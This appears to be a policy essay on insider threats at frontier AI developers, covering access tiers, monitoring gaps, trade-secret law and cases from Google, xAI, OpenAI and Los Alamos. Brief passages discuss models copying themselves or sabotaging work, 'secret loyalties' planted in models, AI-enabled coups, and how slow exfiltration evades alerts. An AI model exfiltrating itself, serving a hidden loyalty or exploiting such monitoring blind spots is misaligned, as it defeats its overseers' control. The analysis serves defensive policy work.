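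Even a well-founded refusal of access can hold back a career. An engineer who is not allowed to join the team working on the newest model misses the experience that leads to promotion, and confidentiality may prevent her from showing other employers what she did instead. The effect can build up, because managers tend to choose people who already have access. The consequences may be more serious for foreign workers, since someone on an H-1B visa who loses their job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Developers could reduce these harms by keeping promotion criteria separate from access and offering work of similar standing outside the restricted projects.

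A 2022 review by Ravid and colleagues, which combined 94 samples of workers, found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance and found that it slightly increased stress. The review covered productivity monitoring, so it does not show whether security monitoring detects theft, but it suggests that developers should not expect monitoring to improve their staff's work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights listed what courts should consider when an employer reads staff messages, including whether the employer gave advance notice and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

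Lower-paid workers may face the most intrusive checks even if they can do the least harm. A data worker who grades answers in a browser cannot copy the weights, yet workers at Mercor claim that the company recorded their screens, which Mercor disputes. An executive with no technical access may still be able to order an exception to the rules or hear about every secret project. A developer that monitors the data worker's screen but exempts the executive's messages is basing its checks on seniority rather than on how much harm each person could do.

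A suspension also costs contractors more than employees. An employee usually keeps her salary during an investigation, but a contractor paid by the hour through a labelling firm loses her income as soon as the developer closes her account. The developer may need to close both accounts immediately, but it can require the labelling firm to pay the contractor for her expected hours until someone has reviewed the case, and to give her back her work if the suspicion proves wrong.

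## Detecting and punishing breaches of access rules

A developer can dismiss or sue an insider for breaking an access rule only after someone notices the breach and finds out what happened. Some breaches leave no record, and even a clear record may not prove a crime.

### What monitoring can and cannot see

Suppose an engineer has permission to read a set of chip designs and decides to take them to a rival. Software can flag the burst of activity in the file server's logs if he downloads them all in one night. But if he opens a few a day, as his job requires, and photographs the screen with his own phone, his access records look the same as an honest colleague's.

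| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which account opened or copied a file, and when | The reason, and who was really using the account |
| Alerts on unusual use | Sudden changes, such as bulk downloads | Slow copying that resembles ordinary work |
| Device controls | Transfers to USB drives, personal accounts or unapproved software | Photographs of a screen, conversations and private devices |
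| Cameras and badge records | Who entered a room, or whose badge opened the door | Rooms without cameras, and borrowed badges |
| Exit checks | Recent transfers, and copies on returned equipment | Copies at home, and what the person remembers |
| Internal investigation | Connections between separate records, and the person's explanation | Private accounts and devices |

Alert software usually compares a person's activity with their own past activity or with that of colleagues in similar jobs. Research is hard to monitor this way because the work is irregular, and someone who joins a new project may open hundreds of unfamiliar files in a week. If a thief starts copying files soon after joining the company, the software may treat the copying as normal for that person. As with vetting, a more sensitive check also flags more honest people, and after enough false alarms investigators may stop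 looking carefully.

Device controls can block a transfer as well as record it. Data-loss prevention software, for example, checks files leaving a laptop for the names, markings or digital fingerprints of confidential documents. It may not recognise confidential text pasted into a new file. Blocking interrupts legitimate work, so a company may choose only to record suspicious transfers and review them after the files have left.

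When someone resigns, the company collects their laptop and badge, closes their accounts and may ask them to confirm in writing that they have kept nothing. By then any planned theft has probably already happened, so a useful exit check covers many months of logs. The company also has to keep the laptop unwiped, because wiping it for the next employee destroys evidence.

Investigators can search the company's equipment but generally need consent or a court order to search a private account. They also have to decide when to confront the suspect. Waiting may reveal an accomplice or a buyer, but it leaves the suspect with access in the meantime.

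Dismissal ends a person's access but does not recover anything they copied. Most American employers can dismiss someone without first proving misconduct, unless the real reason is unlawful, such as retaliation against a protected whistleblower. British employers generally need a fair reason and a fair procedure once someone qualifies for protection against unfair dismissal. Closing an account can set off sabotage the person prepared earlier. In 2019, the manufacturer Eaton disabled the account of Davis Lu, a software developer, and code he had planted locked thousands of users out of its network. In 2025, a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

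### Trade secret law

In a civil suit, a company can demand documents and question the former employee under oath. Prosecutors can obtain warrants to search homes and private accounts, but they must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The law protects a trade secret only if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Access rules can help a developer prove in court that it took such measures. A short list of people authorised to read its training code, together with their signed agreements, provides much of the evidence it needs. If every employee can read the code, the developer may struggle to prove that it treated the code as a secret.

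Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue someone who improperly acquires, uses or discloses its trade secrets. A judge can award damages and order the person to return files or stop using them. The Act doesn't let a judge bar someone from taking a new job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely on what they know. California also voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. It is therefore hard to stop a researcher who takes no files from joining a competitor, although she still breaks the law if she passes a secret to her new employer.

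Two federal crimes cover the worst cases. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison for each count. Economic espionage carries up to 15, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it.

### Computer misuse after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Some courts applied it to employees who used their legitimate access for a forbidden purpose, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. His department allowed him to use the database, but only for police work. The Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access,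 because the phrase covers people who obtain information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain.

The ruling makes least privilege more useful to a developer. If all 1,000 employees may open a folder of research code, none of them breaks this part of the Act by copying it for a rival. If only 20 may open it, anyone else who does so is probably in breach. The Court did not decide whether a written policy is enough to put a folder off limits or whether a technical barrier is needed, so a developer that relies on a policy alone is taking a risk.

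The Act still applies to former staff who get back in. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of David Nosal, whose associates had used a current employee's password after their old company withdrew their access. Prosecutors charged Lu under the Act's separate offence of intentionally causing damage.

British law makes it easier for employers to act against staff who misuse their access. In 1999 the House of Lords ruled that an employee permitted to open only the customer accounts assigned to her can commit an offence under the Computer Misuse Act by opening others, even if she is technically able to open them.

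### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software of Google's supercomputing data centres. He became a permanent resident in 2021, before the thefts began.

From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding uploaded Google's files to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into one machine for training models. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

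Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about the offer or the company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While he was in China, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

Google missed the uploads for about 18 months. Spread evenly over the period, 1,000 files would be about three a day, too few for an alert based only on volume. According to the indictment, Google noticed a new upload in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He then downloaded the earlier files to his own computer and resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors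 in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network history, found the older uploads and discovered from camera footage that someone else had scanned his badge.

The first inquiry failed because Google relied on Ding's explanation of one upload. If Google had searched his full history in early December, it might have found the earlier uploads before he downloaded them.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Each theft count carried a maximum of 10 years in prison and each espionage count 15, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, while he was taking the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied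 to a Chinese government talent programme only later in 2023.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The sentence is far below the maximum but about twice the top of the standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too lenient. The range may be low because the sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, which is hard to prove when the owner still has its files.

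Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Sanctions can restrict companies that an American criminal court can't easily reach, but they do not return the files.

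### Xuechen Li and xAI

Xuechen Li joined xAI as an early engineer in 2024 and helped train its Grok models. xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system on 25 July, shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. The company also accused him of renaming files and deleting records to hide the copying. He had recently sold about $7 million of xAI shares.

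According to xAI, its staff did not discover the copying until 11 August, about two weeks after Li resigned, when they reviewed logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. The company alleges that Li admitted taking files when its representatives questioned him a few days later.

In early September a federal judge, Rita Lin, issued an emergency order requiring Li to hand over xAI's material and temporarily barring him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor. The order was not a final ruling that he had stolen anything. xAI also sued OpenAI. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it. A company can therefore get a quick order against a former employee and still struggle to show that a competitor received or used its secrets.

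### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan in July 2025 as an engineer on its product team. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*, prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the executive conference room, which only executives and their assistants could book. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials.

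The prosecutors allege that around 28 September 2026 he hid a recorder there, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board that costs $24 on Amazon. The prosecutors also allege that he had asked a workplace tool where leaders and outside partners met, and that someone had used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, relaying Fortune, adds that he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and asked an internal tool about meetings with Saudi officials. An engineer could have an innocent reason for most of these searches, so they would have been weak grounds for an alert before anyone found the recorder.

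OpenAI's security team found the listening device in a conference room on 30 September. The room had no camera, but other cameras had filmed Alfozan near it almost a dozen times that month, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI used its own models to study the device and identify a suspect. It also installed a camera in the room, which filmed Alfozan looking behind the television in early October. Waiting to act produced stronger evidence but left a suspected spy in the building for several more days.

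KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes footage from 5 October as showing him planting the device. But the device had been discovered five days earlier, which fits better with the other accounts, in which he was checking on it.

The memory card in the hidden recorder contained no files, but investigators later recovered 540 recordings from another of Alfozan's devices. Prosecutors say dozens of them captured OpenAI meetings, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that at least one included representatives of a foreign government, and that he had sorted AI-generated transcripts by date and content. If these accounts are right, he recorded many meetings before anyone noticed. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign he had improperly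 accessed weights, source code or customer data, but this did not rule out the loss of research ideas discussed in meetings.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. This charge is easier to prove than trade secret theft or espionage, because prosecutors do not have to show that the conversations contained a trade secret or that he meant to help a foreign state.

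On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse ordered the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case held as a flight risk. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI initiative, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyer at the time, William Pernik, stressed that prosecutors had not charged him with acting as a foreign agent. In November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

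Tse released Alfozan on 24 November on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, saying there was "no spy story". At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade secret material on Alfozan's computer. An employee may have such material for legitimate reasons, so this alone does not prove theft. The next day, prosecutors asked a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

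### Which breaches narrower access would have stopped

Stricter role-based access might have reduced what Ding took, since his files covered chips, networking equipment and the software that coordinates them, and few engineers need detailed documents on all three. But he would still have had the files for his own work, and a Chinese competitor might have found those valuable.

If xAI's account is correct, narrower access would probably have done less to stop Li, because an engineer who trains a company's main model needs many of its most sensitive files. Software that blocked the transfer, or an alert that someone read the same day, would have been more useful. A two-person rule for copying weights would not have covered the documents in either case.

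The OpenAI rule that Alfozan allegedly broke was strict enough. He had no permission to enter the room, but apparently nothing physically stopped him. A lock that opened only for authorised badges, along with regular searches for hidden devices, would have enforced the rule. Restrictions on foreign persons would not have covered him or Ding, because both were permanent residents.

Tiered access would have worked best against the contractors who used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work, because denying them the model would not have slowed that work.

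These few cases are a poor sample of insider theft. They include only people whom someone noticed, so they may leave out careful thieves, and none is known to have involved a frontier model's weights.

### What developers must tell the authorities

Most information about insider breaches comes from prosecutors or from companies that choose to sue. In April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote directly to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab to request information. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*, they asked each company to describe how it detects Chinese espionage, manages insider threats from China, secures sensitive model information and notifies the government of a security threat.

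Unlike a subpoena, a letter from senators doesn't legally require an answer, so a company can reply vaguely or not at all. No company appears to have published a reply by early December. The questions were also limited to China, so a company could answer them fully without describing how it would catch an employee who sold secrets to an American competitor or recorded meetings for his own benefit.

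California's SB 53 imposes broader duties. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside and outside the company, and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state a summary of those internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same text. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the frameworks. A developer with weak protection against insiders can comply by describing that protection accurately and following its own framework.

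California also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model and nobody had yet been hurt, this provision would not require the developer to tell the state.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more of the companies that sign it. They must protect against insider threats, including attempts by models to copy themselves or sabotage the company's work, and describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. The suggested protections include background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, whether or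 not it injures anyone. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but developers that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The conduct alleged against Ding, Li and Alfozan would not clearly have required an incident report under either system, because the secrets were not known to include weights and nobody was physically harmed.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers give regulators a separate, confidential annex on insiders' means, motive and opportunity. For means, the developer would report whether its internal models give more help with weapons or hacking than public ones. For motive, it would report evidence from vetting and security violations. For opportunity, it would state roughly how many employees and contractors can query, fine-tune or read the weights of its riskiest internal models, and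 how many can use versions with fewer safeguards. It would also report the results of tests in which people play insiders working with a foreign state. If a serious incident undermined the developer's earlier case that its internal use was safe, it would have to submit a full update within 14 days.

Confidentiality is meant to stop a malicious insider from using a detailed account of the controls to avoid them. This is a good reason to keep alert thresholds and investigation methods secret, but a weaker reason to hide the number of people who can copy the weights. Outsiders could use that number to compare the company with RAND's suggested limit of 20, and it would give a thief little practical help. Publishing such figures would also be useful because, as the proposal acknowledges, the value of reporting depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive.

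A regulator that collected these annexes would hold descriptions of several developers' weaknesses in one place, and foreign intelligence services would want them. It could reduce the risk of theft by reading the most sensitive parts on the developers' premises and keeping only its conclusions.

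## One rule for everyone or different rules by role and status

A uniform rule applies the same access conditions to everyone at a developer, whatever their role, employer or nationality. Role-based tiers set stricter conditions for people who could do more harm, so an engineer with access to model weights faces deeper vetting than an accountant. Status-based tiers set different conditions for groups such as contractors, secondees and foreign persons.

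Most real systems combine these designs. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose role-based tiers, with grades that depend on the access a job involves. But everyone who works unescorted in a Red Zone, the draft's shielded work area, meets the same standard, and the tier determines who may enter. Under the NIST text underlying the draft, organisations may screen suppliers' staff by criteria that include citizenship and nationality, but Thiergart and colleagues add no nationality test.

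A developer can also apply one rule to an action instead of a person. If two people must approve any copying of the weights, neither a founder nor a contractor can do it alone. Such a rule adds little work because few people ever ask to copy the weights.

### The case for each design

Uniform rules are hard to bend for favourites. If guards search every bag, they don't have to decide whether to offend a vice-president, and an engineer born in Tehran has no reason to wonder why they searched her bag. Uniform rules are also easy to audit. If everyone must complete the same form, a missing form is a breach. Under a tiered system, an auditor must first work out which form each person should have completed.

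A single standard for everyone is hard to choose. If it is strict enough for people who can copy the model weights, it is expensive and intrusive for a receptionist, but a standard that suits the receptionist does little to protect the weights. A strict uniform rule does have the benefit, as its supporters can point out, of vetting people before they move into sensitive jobs. But a check made years earlier is a poor guide if most malicious insiders become a threat only after joining, as Martin and Mercer found.

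Role-based tiers avoid much of this waste. Just Security points out that the US government already grades its jobs by the damage the people in them could do. Because the developer grades the job before it knows who will fill it, a manager has less opportunity to invent a condition to keep out a particular person.

A job's access level can become outdated, however, as the work changes. Suppose a developer hires an engineer to write testing software and later lets her read weights to fix a failed training run. If she keeps the permission, she has a custodian's access but has passed only an ordinary employee's checks. Her manager may not think that one repair justifies reviewing the job's level. Managers also have a reason to understate how sensitive a vacancy is, because a higher level delays the start date. Publishing a count of exceptions internally would help limit these mismatches, but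 someone has to keep the count up to date.

Status-based tiers can be applied quickly, because a developer knows on the first day who employs a worker and can restrict access before it has investigated anything. Speed mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply with an order about foreign persons. Export law may also require a developer to restrict access by status. Status can also reflect how much the developer knows about a worker, since it may have seen only an agency's certificate for a contractor's background check.

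Status is a much weaker guide to whether someone will steal. The evidence is limited to individual cases and arguments, since nobody has published theft rates at frontier developers by nationality or employer. Restrictions on foreign persons would have missed both Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan. The studies of Chinese scientists in America suggest that restrictions may also drive people away. Just Security notes that China recruits through programmes such as Qiming and has approached leading researchers with no ties to the country, so it could benefit from American restrictions on Indian or Canadian engineers as well as Chinese ones.

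Employment status is a better reason to delay access than to deny it permanently. A developer could keep every new contractor off sensitive systems until its own staff had repeated the agency's checks, then give the contractor the same access as anyone else in the same job. This makes up for what the developer does not know about new contractors without assuming they are less honest.

### The designs applied to a developer of 2,000 people

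Suppose a developer has 2,000 people, of whom 1,790 are employees, 200 are contractors and 10 are secondees. Of the employees, 490 are foreign persons. Forty jobs require direct access to the model weights. Employees hold 34 of these jobs, contractors hold five and a secondee holds one. Twelve of the 34 employees are foreign persons.

Deep vetting at this company consists of a full disclosure form, interviews and continuous monitoring, and rejects one person in 20. The status-based tier admits employees who are citizens, permanent residents or protected refugees, and bars everyone else without investigating them. All these figures are invented.

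| Design | Deeply vetted | Barred although their job needs the weights | Able to reach the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule with an ordinary check | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Uniform rule with deep vetting | 2,000 | 2 | 1,900 |
| Role-based tier | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Status-based tier | 0 | 18 | 1,300 |
| Role-based and status-based tiers together | 22 | 19 | 21 |

If the developer applied deep vetting to everyone, it would reject 100 people, 98 of whom have jobs that never involve the weights. It would have to dismiss them or create a second, lower standard, which would end the uniform rule. If each investigation took 20 hours, vetting everyone would take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for about 22 investigators. Vetting only the 40 people who need the weights would take 800 hours.

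A company adds a role-based tier when it limits access to the weights to people whose work requires it. Supporters of uniform rules could fairly object that no sensible company would skip that limit and let 1,900 people open the weights just because they had passed a check, but the limit still makes the rules differ by role.

The status-based tier leaves 1,300 people with access. To leave fewer compromised people with access than the role-based tier does, it would have to exclude people who are far more dangerous than those it admits. Suppose that contractors, secondees and foreign persons are each *k* times as likely to be compromised as the other employees. The expected number of compromised people with access is then proportional to 1,300 under the status-based tier and to 22 + 18*k* under the role-based tier, before any vetting. The two are equal when

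*k* = (1,300 − 22) / 18 = 71.

If deep vetting also catches 80% of the compromised people in the 40 jobs, *k* would have to be about 360.

Few people would defend a status-based tier on its own. A more plausible proposal is to bar outsiders and foreign persons from the 40 sensitive jobs, 18 of which they now hold, and vet everyone else in those jobs. If each of those 18 people posed 10 times the risk of each of the others (*k* = 10), barring them would remove about 89% of the group's risk before vetting. If *k* were 1, it would remove 45%, the same as barring any other 18. The benefit depends on *k*, but the developer would lose 18 of the 40 people who know how to do the work whatever the value of *k*.

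Export law would not necessarily require that loss. If one of the 38 people in the role-based tier were a Chinese citizen who also needed export-controlled chip designs, a technology control plan could block her access to those files while she waited for a licence and let her keep working with the weights.

The role-based tier looks best in the table partly because the table shows only the tier's first day. If managers approved 20 exceptions a year and withdrew only five, about 53 people would have access after one year, more than the 50 that RAND suggests for direct work with the weights. About 98 would have access after four years. The table also leaves out research ideas, which far more than 40 of the 2,000 people would need to know or might overhear.

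### Los Alamos and Klaus Fuchs

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, used all three designs at once. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, everyone on the project needed a security clearance and everyone at the site needed a pass. Badges separated people by role. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Guarding Science* explains that scientists, administrative staff and their secretaries wore the badge for the highest clearance, while steam-plant operators wore a different one. Secretaries' badges depended on what they handled, not on their rank.

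General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to divide knowledge as finely as possible. Under his rules, as the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes them, a person could have only the information needed for the job, and employees were to work in small teams without discussing or inspecting one another's work. In June 1943 Groves agreed with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, on which facts the two laboratories could exchange, and they named the people who could exchange them. The most sensitive matters could be shared only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago.

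Some scientists thought these rules were slowing the project down. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month and compared the policy to working with three hands tied behind one's back. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the discovery that the project could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, and that the project could have had the material 18 months earlier. That figure is an informed guess by a participant who strongly opposed the policy, and it can't be tested.

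Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos more openly. Under his rules, people could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. He also held a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Los Alamos resembled a Red Zone, in that entry was strictly controlled but the scientists inside exchanged information fairly freely.

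Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who fled to Britain in 1933 and later became a British citizen. *What's the Context?* (2020), from a British government history blog, dates his clearance for the British bomb project to 1941. Kassimeris and Price (2023) explain in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* that MI5, the British security service, had concerns about him, but he was cleared after his colleague Rudolf Peierls vouched for him. Fuchs began passing secrets to the Soviet Union the same year. He went to America in 1943 and to Los Alamos in 1944 as a member of the British Mission, a group of scientists Britain had lent to the American bomb project.

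The Americans did not vet Fuchs themselves. According to a 1950 FBI file, Groves accepted a British assurance that Britain's security services had cleared every member of the British Mission, and the Manhattan Project never asked the FBI to investigate any of them. Other scientists who had recently arrived from abroad were among the most likely to face extra checks. Fuchs therefore benefited from a status-based rule, because his place in the mission spared him scrutiny that another German refugee might have received.

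The same thing happened after the war. In October 1947 British officials asked the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the American programme, to clear Fuchs for a visit. The commission agreed 16 days later without asking the FBI for a check. By September 1949 the FBI could tell Britain that Fuchs's name appeared in a captured German document listing communists and Soviet agents, and that his sister's husband had belonged to the American Communist Party. If the FBI had this information in 1947, a search for his name might have exposed him two years earlier. The FBI had a reason to blame other agencies, but its account agrees with the commission's own statement that its policy was to accept British and Canadian clearances.

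A uniform rule under which American investigators vetted everyone would have closed this gap, but it might not have kept Fuchs out. The British had doubts about him but cleared him because they needed physicists, and American investigators under the same pressure might have done the same. In March 1950 the FBI proposed a more modest rule. A foreign service that cleared someone would send a report on its investigation, and the person would complete a questionnaire that the FBI could see. A developer could ask for the same from a ministry that sends a secondee or an agency that supplies a contractor.

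Stricter compartments would probably have helped only a little. Fuchs worked on implosion, the method of compressing a bomb's plutonium core with explosives, so his job entitled him to much of what he gave away. He may have learned more at the colloquium, but nobody knows how much.

Two American citizens also spied at Los Alamos: Theodore Hall, a young physicist from Harvard, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant. A ban on foreign staff would have stopped Fuchs but neither of them. It would also have excluded Otto Frisch and Egon Bretscher, who each led a research group there, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other, yet the Soviet Union could use Hall's material to confirm what Fuchs had supplied. Compartments limit what each insider knows, but a state with two insiders can still combine what they supply.

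Suspicion and monitoring after the war had mixed results. In 1946 Henry Arnold, the security officer at the British atomic research centre, raised concerns about Fuchs, who then worked there. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. Decrypted Soviet messages later pointed to a spy in the wartime British team, and MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* says investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls, both born in Germany. MI5 intercepted Fuchs's letters and calls but again found nothing incriminating. It could not reveal the decrypted messages in court, so it had to persuade him to confess. In March 1950 a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

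Arnold thought it necessary to distrust foreign-born scientists in general. He was right about Fuchs, but the same rule would also have meant distrusting Peierls, and repeated surveillance of Peierls found nothing of concern. Kassimeris and Price show that Fuchs's arrest damaged the careers of other scientists, especially those with foreign origins or left-wing views, and that MI5 watched some of his closest colleagues for years.

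The comparison with a frontier developer has limits. Los Alamos had military guards, and the Army opened private letters and restricted travel. A private company could not easily do any of this. The case is also more relevant to protecting research ideas than model weights, because Fuchs could memorise a bomb design but nobody can memorise weights. Finally, no second laboratory did the same work under different rules, so the bomb's completion in 1945 does not prove that Oppenheimer's openness was necessary or that Groves's restrictions did no serious harm to the work.

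### Whether executives and founders should be exempt

Groves made one of his most important exceptions for Oppenheimer, who had supported communist causes and whose wife and brother had been Communist Party members. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. The next month Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "irrespective of the information which you have" because he considered him essential. In August Oppenheimer reported that the Soviets appeared to have approached staff at Berkeley, but refused to name the friend involved until Groves ordered him to.

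Groves defended the appointment at a 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's clearance. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*, the other side then asked him about the stricter rules that had since come into force. Groves said he would not clear Oppenheimer under those rules as he understood them, and the commission revoked the clearance. The wartime exception still seems to have been a good decision, since the laboratory succeeded and no convincing evidence has emerged that Oppenheimer spied.

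The exception was safer because Oppenheimer had not made it himself. Groves could dismiss him, and counterintelligence agents served as his bodyguards and were with him almost constantly. A founder who exempts himself from his company's access rules may have nobody above him who is able and willing to dismiss him.

Executives have reasons to want an exemption. A chief executive must compare projects that other staff see only in part, and may need an answer when no approver is awake. The company may also depend so heavily on a founder that a failed background check would change nothing. But comparing projects requires summaries and test results, and rarely the ability to copy weights or switch off safeguards. American rules for defence contractors already separate rank from access. A company's board can formally bar a director without clearance from seeing classified information while keeping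 that director on the board.

Executives may also need closer supervision than their technical permissions suggest. *AI Integrity* (2026) treats them as an insider risk partly because they can influence internal reviews. It warns that a sudden jump in AI capability could tempt or pressure them to give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve one person or group. It cites Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. These cases show that executives can deceive investors and regulators for years, but none involved an attempt to take over a state, so they are better evidence about weak internal controls than about coups.

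*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest argument about coups. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse or warn others. The report argues that sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of these people's work and would obey whoever controlled them. A few people with exclusive access to such systems could then plan, hack and persuade on a scale that nobody else could match. The report also warns of secret loyalties, where a model that many institutions have adopted still serves the person who trained it.

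*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) applies a similar argument to access inside a company. In its scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and, without oversight, gradually begin to use it for their own ends. They do not need to steal anything or break into a system, because the company has authorised their access. Vetting for debts or foreign contacts would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

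One objection is that this argument is speculative. No company has attempted anything of the kind, and a model cannot by itself command an army or make officials obey. The argument depends on future systems replacing a large share of the people whose cooperation a coup needs, and on institutions failing to react in time. Its supporters can reply that safeguards are easier to agree on before anyone has such a system, and that most of them take little effort. For example, requiring a second approver for an executive's use of an unrestricted model would add almost no work, so little would be lost if the danger never arrived.

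Another objection is that giving more people access makes theft easier. Security experts want as few people as possible to be able to copy weights, whereas people worried about coups do not want a small group to have a powerful model to itself. A foreign state that stole the model could also use it to seize or keep power. The two aims conflict less if a developer informs more people about a model than it allows to copy the weights. For example, 20 people might be able to copy them, while several hundred know that the model exists, what it can do and which projects are using it. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by committing to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees.

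Sharing the model with the government would not necessarily solve the problem. Officials could stop an executive from misusing it, but Forethought's report also considers heads of state who use AI to escape the limits on their own power. If a chief executive shared secret access with two officials, that would add only two people to the small group that has it. Legislators, courts or independent evaluators would need to know enough to object.

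Rules for executives also need someone to enforce them. The SL5 draft's escort rule makes no exception for a chief executive, but the draft lets the company's own chief security officer certify that a Red Zone meets the standard, and a chief executive can usually dismiss that officer. A board may also find it hard to act against a leader whom staff and investors support. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within five days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, though that dispute was not about access to a model.

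A developer could rely less on the board's courage to enforce the rules by recording executives' requests on a system they can't alter and automatically sending each record to a board committee and an outside evaluator. In an emergency, an executive could act first, as long as the alert went out at the same time. Evaluators should also be able to see how the company divides its computing power. A secret project on a frontier model is likely to need many chips, so an evaluator who can see every large job can ask what each one is for, even if nobody has told her about the project.
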